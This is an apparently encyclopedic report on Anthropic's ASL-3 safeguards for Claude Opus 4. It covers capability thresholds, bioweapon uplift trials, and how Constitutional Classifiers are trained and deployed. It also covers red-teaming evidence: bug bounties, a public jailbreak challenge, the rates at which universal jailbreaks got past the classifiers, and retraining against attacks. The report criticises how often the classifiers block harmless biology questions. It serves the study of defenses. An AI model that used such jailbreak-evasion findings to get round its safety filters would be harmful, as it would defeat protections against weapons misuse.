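# Constitutional Classifiers in production: Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

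## Why did Anthropic release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections?

The American AI company Anthropic released the large language model Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was the first model under Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which sets protections against theft of the model and against its use for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Every earlier Claude model had run under the lighter ASL-2 Standard, as did Sonnet 4. The main addition to the public product was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read users' prompts and Claude's answers in real time and block help with biological weapons.

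Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because its tests had not settled whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. The company's rules require the protections in that case, just as they do when tests show that a model needs them.

### The policy and its thresholds

Those rules make up the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic first published in September 2023. It is a voluntary commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before the launch, governed the decision on Opus 4. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed that July.

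The RSP pairs Capability Thresholds with ASL Standards. A threshold is a level of ability at which the existing safeguards would leave too much risk. A Standard is the set of safeguards that Anthropic must then have in place. Each Standard includes deployment safeguards against misuse and security safeguards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without Anthropic's protections.

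For deployment under ASL-2, Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, enforces a usage policy and runs automated detection of misuse. ASL-3 is much stricter and requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic has to show, by having people attack the system, that realistic adversaries are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. ASL-3 also requires Anthropic to protect the model's weights from non-state attackers. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls for this, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The ASL-3 security requirements don't cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic or sophisticated insiders.

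The threshold at issue for Opus 4 was CBRN-3. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic measures this help by comparing what such people could achieve with full access to the model, given funding and up to a year but no initial specialised expertise, with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. The fixed 2023 baseline matters because a moving one would exclude any help that the previous model already gave. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and it keeps its list of specific worrying capabilities confidential.

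Refusal training alone does not meet the ASL-3 standard, because users can often get around it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across most questions in a dangerous domain. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's technical report on the new safeguards, explains that the company worried particularly about universal jailbreaks because the experts it consulted thought AI would add to the risk mostly through long processes and repeated exchanges. An attacker would therefore need a jailbreak that keeps working. Constitutional Classifiers add a barrier outside the model's own training. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but close to the danger, then generates synthetic prompts and answers of each kind to train the classifiers.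 At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### The decision

Under the RSP, two people decide which Standard a model needs: Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for reducing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the test results for the two models, describes the steps before that decision. The company's Frontier Red Team tested the models and wrote a report, and a separate internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to the two decision-makers. The test scores also went to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on its policy. The testers examined several snapshots from training, including "helpful-only" versions without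 safeguards or harmlessness training. They gave the decision-makers the scores for every snapshot so that a lower score in the final version could not hide an ability seen earlier.

Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the CBRN-3 threshold, but that it could not clearly rule this out. It therefore applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". It did rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4 Standard for Opus 4, and for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. The action was provisional in that Anthropic would continue testing Opus 4 and reserved the right to return it to ASL-2 if the results allowed.

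The ASL-3 precaution was optional when Anthropic first chose it, but required by the time Claude Opus 4 was released. Anthropic pointed out that the RSP allows it to deploy a model under a higher Standard than it is sure the model needs. Testing of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had put that model safely below the threshold but had also shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. After that model launched in February 2025, Anthropic decided to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary. By May, it had to. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic must treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below it, and the company had just reported that it could not show this for Opus 4.

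In its technical report, Anthropic gave two reasons for applying the protections early. It wanted to be ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to need several rounds of refinement. Starting early also had a commercial advantage, since a company that reaches the ASL-3 threshold unprepared has to find interim measures of equal strength or withdraw the model. Anthropic had begun building the safeguards before it decided to apply them early. In October 2024, it described real-time classifiers for prompts and answers as part of the ASL-3 safeguards its teams were building.

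### The planning trial

The evidence closest to the definition of CBRN-3 was a controlled trial that measured "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the internet alone. Anthropic recruited participants through two outside contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

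The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. The uplift for Sonnet 3.7, regraded on the same updated rubric, was 1.53 times. Such trials were rare at the time. Among the seven AI companies compared in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had one.

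Anthropic judged these figures against two limits. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more, or a "raw" uplift of 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the first limit, but Anthropic reasonably concluded that it was too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections.

One reason is that the RSP puts the burden of proof on Anthropic. The company has to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold even after further gains from widely accessible techniques, such as better prompting, added tools or extra training. The policy also includes some margin in case someone steals the model and improves it. A test result just under the threshold leaves almost no room for these improvements.

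The other is noise in the scores. With a control score of 25%, the limit of 2.8 corresponds to an assisted score of 70%. The Opus 4 group averaged 63%, with a stated margin of 13 points either way, so 70% was well within the margin. The ratio is also sensitive to the control group's score. If those 8 to 10 people had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of exactly 2.8. Sonnet 4 scored 42%, with a margin of 11 points, so even the top of its range was far below 70%.

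An uplift of 5 times, the upper limit, was impossible in this trial. Because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans from every participant with Opus 4 would have produced an uplift of only 4 times. The alternative limit was also out of reach if "raw" uplift means the difference between the two scores, because that difference could not exceed 0.75. This means the trial could clear a model or leave its status open, but it could not place one in the range that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. Its result of less than 5 times for Opus 4 is therefore no evidence of safety.

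Anthropic acknowledged that it is uncertain how far these numbers apply to a real attempt. It described text-based trials as much weaker proxies for one, since a real attempt also requires materials, persistence and "tacit knowledge", the hands-on skill that people acquire in a laboratory rather than from a text. This suggests the trial overstated the danger. The time limit suggests the opposite, since participants had two days and CBRN-3 allows an attacker up to a year. Every participant, with or without Claude, hit critical failures. Opus 4 made the plans much better but did not make any of them sound, which is roughly what one would expect of a model near the threshold but not clearly over it.

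### The other tests

Deloitte also supplied the main expert judgement. Staff with extensive biosecurity experience spent three days in long conversations with both helpful-only and ordinary versions of the models. They had no numerical threshold to apply and were asked to judge whether deployment without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. For Opus 4, they noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon. For Sonnet 4, they saw some improvement, but not enough to matter. Both models still made critical errors that, in Anthropic's summary, would have prevented success "for many actors". Some actors might still succeed, and a safeguard against catastrophe has to be designed with them in mind. Several outside testers also reported that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

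The automated tests gave mixed results. The most worrying came from two long virology tasks that the model had to complete from start to finish using software tools. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 capability and a score above 80% as a sign of it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, which was in the range that called for more evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so these tasks didn't rule out ASL-3 capability for it either, which is slightly at odds with how confidently Anthropic cleared it. Anthropic based that decision on all the evidence, including the uplift trial and the expert sessions.

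On other tests, Opus 4 scored about the same as earlier models, or the test was no longer informative. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27 and close to the older Sonnet 3.7's 18, although Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable. On a virology test with images, it exceeded the expert average of 22.1%, but Sonnet 3.7 had already done so. It matched or beat human experts on three of four sets of laboratory-biology questions but did much worse than them on the fourth, which tested interpreting figures. In a test of whether models could evade DNA-synthesis companies' screening, no model completed the whole task.

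This evidence is limited in two ways. It was almost entirely biological, because Anthropic ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear evaluations of its own and relied on government partners for those. It also relied heavily on Deloitte, which graded the planning trial, conducted the expert sessions, wrote the 33 questions and helped to develop the virology tasks. The results are therefore not fully independent, which makes their agreement somewhat weaker evidence.

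Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-4 more easily. The corresponding threshold, CBRN-4, applies to models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme with its own expert teams. One specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned helpful-only versions of the model for two days and found some uplift in at least one place, but about the same overall ability as Sonnet 3.7. On four of six computational-biology tasks, every model scored clearly below the level of concern. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from the threshold. However, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected on launch day that the company had dropped an earlier promise to specify ASL-4 more fully by then.

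### What Anthropic told the public

In its official announcement, Anthropic repeated that it did not know whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and presented early adoption as a way to develop and refine them before they became necessary. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, was blunter in a TIME interview, reported in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said a person could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu, "and basically, our modeling ...".

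Taken alone, that sentence goes further than the published results, in which no participant produced a plan free of critical failures. Kaplan qualified it in the same interview, telling Perrigo, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." He said the model was close enough that the company could not rule the risk out, and that it wanted to "bias towards caution" where things were unclear. He added that Anthropic could lower the protections to ASL-2 if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them. He said of the uplift trials only that Opus 4 had done significantly better than Google search and earlier models, and the figures support this.

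Kaplan also acknowledged that the company did not want its safeguards to get in the way of paying customers. Claude's annualised revenue was then more than $2 billion, and Anthropic argued that the RSP gave it a financial reason to finish its protections on time, because it could not release its best models without them. Kaplan said the safeguards were justified despite uncertainty about the risk because the possible harm was so large. He told Perrigo that most terrorist attacks might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had just killed millions.

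## How were the classifiers changed for production, and what did they cost users?

For production, Anthropic made the classifiers smaller, aimed them only at biological weapons and set a lower target for false positives, the legitimate prompts and answers that a classifier blocks. It published no false-positive rate for Claude Opus 4, but its later statements suggest that the classifiers blocked fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. People who work in biology were probably blocked far more often.

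### How a request passes through the system

Anthropic has not described the deployed classifiers in detail. It refers readers to its earlier research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). In that design, an input classifier reads the user's whole prompt alongside a description of what counts as harmful. If its score passes a threshold, the system blocks the request. Otherwise Claude, which is also trained to refuse harmful requests, starts to answer, and an output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word). Each score estimates, from the text so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If a score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

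Because the output classifier scores each token, users can read a harmless answer while Claude is still writing it. But some harmful text may appear before the classifier stops an answer. Sharma and colleagues examined 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks, and another language model judged that the classifier had stopped 117 of them too late.

To train the output classifier, the researchers labeled each example answer as a whole, harmful or harmless, and had the classifier predict that label from the text up to each token. Early in training, the prediction was the score at the current token. It then shifted gradually to the highest score so far, because in real use the system cannot take back a decision to stop. The prediction was (1 − ω) times the current score plus ω times the highest score so far, with ω rising from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

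### How the rules become training data

The constitution for the research version for chemical weapons listed harmful uses and harmless ones. The harmless list included common medications, the chemistry of cooking and many subjects outside chemistry. For Opus 4, Anthropic added a third class, permissible uses that are close to harmful ones. This class matters a great deal to scientists because it would include legitimate research that resembles weapons work. Anthropic has not published its contents, but it trained the classifiers to allow permitted uses, so these requests should presumably get through.

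To turn such rules into examples, a helpful-only model writes prompts across the categories and then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. The researchers make more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known jailbreak formats, without changing the meaning. They also mix in ordinary harmless material from outside contractors, and use no customer conversations for this. After training, they choose the thresholds that catch the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under set limits.

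Sharma and colleagues found that training on examples generated from the harmless list also improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that confuses harmless requests with harmful ones needs a higher threshold to stay within its false-positive limit, so it misses more attacks. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by adding harmless subjects that an earlier version had wrongly blocked to the list and retraining the classifier.

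### From research to launch

The first prototype was unusable as a product because its classifiers, built from the mid-sized model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, blocked about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, the researchers switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the harmless list and reset the thresholds. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points with a constitution for chemical weapons. The same method gave a false-positive rate of about 1.74% with the prototype's broader CBRN constitution.

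Covering more subjects therefore seems to burden users more, which is a practical reason to start with one. Anthropic said it covered only biological weapons at launch because they made up the vast majority of the risk, but outside testers soon questioned that choice. Anthropic also said it was considering extending coverage to some other CBRN threats. Even within biology, it did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, or jailbreaks that work on only a few questions.

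Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the other two changes. The production classifiers were smaller than those tested in an earlier public challenge, and they had a lower target for false positives. Anthropic warned that these changes might make the deployed system less robust. The report doesn't give the classifiers' size or the false-positive target.

Smaller classifiers take less compute to run, but Sharma and colleagues found that, at a fixed level of robustness, larger classifiers generally blocked fewer legitimate chemistry questions. Anthropic was reducing both size and false positives, so it had to compensate in other ways or accept less robustness. The narrower scope and better training data may have been enough, but the published evidence does not show how much robustness the company gave up.

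### What a blocked user can do

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 in September 2025. According to Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a user whose request is blocked gets an error message and can edit the request, send feedback or continue the conversation with Claude Sonnet 4, which runs under ASL-2. For developers who build Claude into their own software, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* recommends code that detects a block and automatically sends the request to Sonnet 4.

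With this fallback, the user often gets a worse answer after a false positive instead of no answer. That is still a real loss in biology, because Sonnet 4 did clearly worse than Opus 4 in Anthropic's biological tests.

The help pages also list common causes of false positives. Some have nothing to do with biology, such as encoded data, long, complicated instructions, and the character strings that programmers use to identify versions of their code. This fits the research design, in which the input classifier also learns to block attempts at coded communication on any subject. Anthropic suggests that developers avoid biological topics if their application doesn't need them, but this doesn't help people who work in biology.

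Those users can ask for an exemption. Anthropic offers exemptions to organisations it has an established relationship with, after manually checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its usage policy. An approved organisation is exempt only from certain classifier actions, and Anthropic still monitors its use and can switch the classifiers back on.

This arrangement suits a pharmaceutical company better than a student or a new laboratory, which may have no such relationship. Anyone who deceives the vetters or steals an exempt customer's access key can also get around the classifiers, so Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys. Anthropic also sees a security benefit, because legitimate users who can apply for an exemption have less reason to look for a jailbreak.

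### The false-positive figures

The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals is an uncertain starting point. Sharma and colleagues measured it on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals. Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant.

When Opus 4 launched, Anthropic said that it had reduced false positives "significantly" since the research phase and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but it gave no numbers. The system card reports how often Opus 4 refused harmless requests, but not how often this happened with the classifiers switched on, which is the figure customers needed.

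When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it claimed to have cut the classifiers' false positives tenfold since first describing them, and by half since launching Opus 4, in a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5*. It did not give the starting rate, so the later rates can only be inferred. If it started from 0.38%, the rate would have been about 0.076% for Opus 4 in May and 0.038% in September. If it started from the 1.74% in the same paper, the rates would have been about 0.35% and 0.17%.

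A later paper makes the lower figures more likely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "last generation" system refused 0.073% of production traffic, while a newer system, whose "exchange classifier" reads each answer together with its prompt, refused 0.038%. Both rates are almost identical to those inferred from the September claim.

The 0.073% rate may not apply to Opus 4 at launch, because the paper does not identify the last-generation system as the one Anthropic launched. The researchers tested that system on Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a constitution for CBRN weapons in general. But Anthropic had also used Sonnet 3.7 to test its ASL-3 classifiers before the launch, in a bug bounty that paid people to find jailbreaks, so the two systems are probably closely related.

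Cunningham and colleagues reported a rate of 0.05% for their final system. They measured it in a "shadow deployment" on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real requests without acting on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* correctly describes this as an 87% drop from the original system. The rate is slightly higher than the exchange classifier's 0.038%, but the final system needed less compute and was more robust.

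| System | Share of traffic refused | Refusals per million | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research prototype | about 44% | 440,000 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Research version, chemical weapons | 0.38% (increase) | 3,800 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 0.076% | 760 | Inference from the September claim |
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 0.038% | 380 | Inference from the September claim |
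| "Last generation" | 0.073% | 730 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Final system, December 2025 | 0.050% | 500 | Cunningham and colleagues |

These rates are only roughly comparable because Sharma and colleagues counted additional refusals per conversation, whereas Cunningham and colleagues counted every query that the final system flagged. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but some of the flagged queries may have been dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many flags were mistakes, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on false positives.

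### The cost in compute

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the research version, which used Haiku classifiers to guard a Sonnet model, added 23.7% to the cost of running Sonnet. They based the estimate on 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, priced at Anthropic's public rates. Anthropic has elsewhere put the cost of using a Haiku filter on Sonnet at about 25%.

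The same classifiers would add proportionally less to the cost of a more expensive model. Anthropic described the overhead for Opus 4 only as "moderate", so outsiders had to guess. One blogger estimated about 1%. A reader replied that 4% was more likely, because Opus 4 cost customers five times as much as Sonnet, and that 10% was plausible if Opus cost Anthropic only about twice as much to run. If Opus 4 also cost five times as much to run, the research figure of 23.7% would become 4.7%.

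Sharma and colleagues presented their system as viable for deployment. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that its compute use and refusal rate had limited its viability. Their own exchange classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute than the last-generation system, so they looked for ways to avoid running a large classifier on every request.

The final system begins with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the internal activations Claude already produces while it answers. The probe adds almost no compute, and it checks all traffic. When its score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, the system also runs a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Because a high probe score leads to a second check instead of an immediate refusal, the probe's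 threshold can be fairly low without annoying many users.

Anthropic says this system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Opus 4. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it costs 3.5% as much as the last-generation system. Together, these figures imply that the older system would have added nearly 30% on the same traffic. That estimate is only an inference from a rounded number, but it is well above the outside guesses. If the launch system had similar costs, "moderate" understated them.

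### Who gets blocked

Most requests have nothing to do with biology, so an average over all traffic is a poor measure of how often biologists, the users most likely to be blocked, are affected. The best available evidence on them comes from Anthropic's test of retraining a classifier against new jailbreaks. The classifier blocked 17.9% of the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, before retraining and 21.5% afterwards. Anthropic does not say that it deployed this classifier.

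Even so, 17.9% is more than 200 times the rate inferred for Opus 4, but the two figures are compatible. Suppose 4 in every 1,000 requests were questions of this kind, and the classifiers blocked 17.9% of them and nothing else. The block rate across all traffic would be 0.07%. If each question carried the same independent risk, a biologist who asked ten of them would have an 86% chance of being blocked at least once. A typical user sending ten requests would have a chance below 1%.

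The burden on most biologists was probably lighter than this, because their work isn't a series of exam questions. The chemistry results, all from one set of classifiers, give some idea of the range. Those classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points overall, but they blocked 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA and 1.5% of those in MMLU, a more general exam set. In a sample of real chats about chemistry, Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the model's own refusals, about nine times the overall increase.

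Sharma and colleagues blamed the problem on the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material and expected better models to reduce it. The later design may not have helped scientists as much as the averages suggest. Cunningham and colleagues mention that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with, but they don't say how often, and they give no separate rate for scientists using the final system.

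There were few complaints when Opus 4 launched. The blogger who had guessed how much compute the classifiers used asked on Twitter for examples of false positives and received only a handful. One was a harmless prompt that sounded suspicious, and another came from someone reading through scientific documents. An informal request like this can't establish a false positive rate, but the result is consistent with most users never noticing the safeguard.

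Complaints were more prominent in 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with stricter filters that also covered hacking. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the company was working to reduce false positives but had no plans to abandon its aggressive approach. In one independent test, the filters blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions (36%). The test was small and run at a single point in time, and Anthropic can adjust the filters without changing the model. Still, the result suggests that the low averages reported for Sonnet 4.5 don't carry over to Fable 5, at least for academic questions.

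Anthropic now automatically switches the conversation to another model by default when the filters block a request to Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1. That model has its own filters, which may also block the request. A user who switches back can trigger the same block again because the original request is still in the conversation.

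## What evidence did Anthropic give that the safeguards were sufficient?

Anthropic's tests showed that jailbreaks against its classifiers were hard to find and often made the model less useful. They also showed that Anthropic could quickly retrain the classifiers against known attacks. These results support its claim that it had made sustained misuse of Claude Opus 4 much harder. The evidence is weaker on whether an attacker could get enough help in a day or two. Most of the published figures also come from automated tests or from classifiers that Anthropic did not launch.

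Anthropic made its argument in the ASL-3 Deployment Safeguards Report and released a redacted version. The test results are measurements, but the conclusion that they are good enough depends on judgements about how attackers would behave. Anthropic did not publish most of the details behind those judgements.

### What counted as sufficient

The RSP requires safeguards that withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean that it had to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use a CBRN weapon, then create significant obstacles to them. It didn't set a numerical target because it knew of no solid real-world statistics for calculating the risk.

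Anthropic acknowledged that the standard could be read more strictly, as requiring it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, or to stop every attempt on the main paths. It rejected both readings, partly because the RSP also requires monitoring and rapid fixes, which would be unnecessary if the defences had to be perfect. It added that when it made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and that the standard was meant to change this.

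The safeguards don't have to be perfect, but under the RSP they must make realistic attackers "highly unlikely" to get consistent, dangerous help. Showing that the safeguards are a significant obstacle is not enough, because a skilled attacker could still have a good chance of getting past them.

### The assumed attacker

Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would pursue the kind of weapon the classifiers cover. It based this on advice from Deloitte, SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

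Such an attacker needs a universal jailbreak that is also "highly effective", meaning that the answers stay detailed and accurate. Novices can't easily check the answers themselves, so an unreliable jailbreak is of limited use to them. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project needed detailed answers at ten steps, the chance of getting all of them would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They stressed that the model was only illustrative, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. With a universal jailbreak, the steps aren't independent, because the same jailbreak works on most of them.

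Anthropic said it could not be confident about how likely a novice was to get a useful plan from Claude in one session and carry it out without further help from Claude. But it thought that someone with months to spend would gain far more from repeated advice, so it "provisionally excluded" short interactions from its main analysis.

Anthropic's own planning trial casts some doubt on this, because Opus 4 made the plans much better within only two days. However, none of the plans was sound, which is some reason to think a real attacker would have to come back for more help.

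Outsiders can't examine the assumption much further. The RSP requires a compelling case that Anthropic has mapped the threats well enough, but for this requirement Anthropic states in the public report only that the details are internal. It withheld them to avoid encouraging misuse, which is a good reason, but readers have to take the most important assumption largely on trust.

### The layers behind the classifiers

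Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to stop every jailbreak, so it added ways to find and fix the ones they missed. The first was offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards. They can use more time and computing power than the real-time classifiers, but they can't stop an answer the user has already received. Anthropic called offline monitoring "an important backstop". Nine months later, Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it had given monitoring less priority because the results weren't actionable enough.

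Anthropic also ran a bug bounty that paid outside researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, with larger rewards for better ones. It calculated that the top reward would equal $520 an hour if a skilled person needed 50 hours. By February 2026, Anthropic had raised the maximum to $45,000, and the program was averaging more than 100 active participants a month. The bounty also let Anthropic check whether its monitoring detected known attacks, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) still listed this as an aim in March 2026.

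Outside firms searched public forums and black markets for unreported jailbreaks. Anthropic expected that it could adjust the classifiers after learning of a jailbreak, often within 1 to 10 days. More basic weaknesses could take weeks or months to fix.

### Human attacks on earlier systems

The most detailed evidence from human attackers concerns earlier classifiers. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten prohibited questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. One report had seemed successful only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

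The researchers then used a sample of the attack prompts to compare defences. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with refusal training alone and 0.5% of the time against one that also had both classifiers. The results are strong, but they come from the prototype that blocked too much ordinary traffic to be usable as a product.

A public challenge in February 2025 tested a different system, trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Of the 13,960 people who tried it, 339 got past the first of eight questions and four got past all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. Anthropic judged that only one of them had a clearly universal jailbreak, while another's was borderline.

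Skill seems to have been a bigger obstacle than time. Fifty hours isn't much for an attacker whose project will take months, but few participants succeeded. The challenge lasted only a week, and all four who succeeded did so in the last two days, so more might have succeeded if it had continued.

Anthropic also made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants got automated feedback on whether their answers were detailed enough, and Anthropic did not fix weaknesses during the challenge. Participants needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback to pass the sixth question. Even people who had already answered seven questions needed at least three hours to answer the last.

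Anthropic also argued that successful jailbreaks produced worse answers. It scored each answer by how many details it shared with an unguarded model's answers. On seven of the eight questions, the average successful jailbreak scored between 59% and 75% of the unguarded average. On the eighth, the jailbreak average was slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic described the unguarded scores as "consistently much higher".

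Most of the jailbreak averages were just above the pass mark, and participants moved on as soon as they passed. Anthropic acknowledged that this probably explains much of the gap. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how much a determined attacker could have extracted.

### Tests of the launch candidate

Before the launch, Anthropic ran automated tests on candidate classifiers. It counted a test as successful if the classifiers blocked either the prompt or the model's answer.

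| Test | Material | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT | Virology questions that exclude some clearly hazardous information | 72.3% |
| Internal trial | Material from a trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| Disguised questions | 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
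| Past attacks | Attacks on an early version that obtained at least half the detail of an unguarded answer | 98.3% (older system: 93.1%) |

The first three tests measured coverage, meaning whether the classifiers recognise dangerous subjects. Anthropic did not aim to block all of WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) or VCT (the Virology Capabilities Test), because neither includes the questions most directly related to the threat. A classifier that blocked everything in them would probably also block a lot of legitimate biology. The internal trial was much closer to the threat, so its 100% result is the most relevant of the three. But its participants may have had little reason to disguise their questions, so the result is weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

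In a test described in the system card, Anthropic gave Opus 4 single, openly harmful requests. With the ASL-3 safeguards on, the system blocked every harmful biology answer that the model had given without them. The overall share of harmless responses rose only from 98.43% to 98.76% because the test also covered many subjects outside biology.

The 99.7% result does concern jailbreaks, but it can't rule out a universal one. The test used 10,000 prompts, 400 for each of 25 questions, and about 30 got through. If Anthropic had applied the same 400 methods to every question, a single method that worked on all 25 would cause only 25 failures, and the classifiers would still block more than 99.7% of the prompts. To rule this out, readers would need to know whether the failures came from a few methods or many, and Anthropic published no breakdown. Its comparison of robustness also used answers from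 the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the classifiers weren't judging answers from the more capable Opus 4.

The new classifiers cut the share of past attacks that got through from 6.9% to 1.7%. This is encouraging, given Anthropic's warning that the smaller production classifiers might be less robust. But people had designed these attacks against an early version of the system, and new attackers would look for weaknesses in the new one.

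Anthropic (2025) ran a bounty programme that offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7. It ended on 18 May, four days before Opus 4 came out. The programme and other testing revealed several methods that could extract relevant information. Anthropic reported that this information was usually much worse than an unguarded model's, "but this has varied", and that it had found effective fixes. It did not say how many people took part, how long they spent or how good the best jailbreak was, so the public knows less about this test than about the others, although it was the closest to real use.

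### Retraining after a jailbreak

To fix a jailbreak, Anthropic has a language model write many variations on it, then trains a new classifier to block them. To test this, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier invited programme into an older and a newer half. Training on variations of the older attacks reduced the success rate of the newer ones from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although putting it into production could take days longer.

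Splitting the prompts by date was sensible, because a real fix also has to work on later attacks. But both halves came from the same programme, so many of the newer attacks probably resembled the older ones. Anthropic noted that retraining helps less against unfamiliar kinds of attack, and expected some future attacks to require entirely different defences. The test also begins after Anthropic has learned of a jailbreak, so it provides no evidence about how long learning of one would take.

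### The trial with a known jailbreak

Anthropic's most direct evidence that a jailbreak can make a model less useful came from a trial with 24 people who had STEM backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours over two to three days to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search tools, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans against a rubric written in advance.

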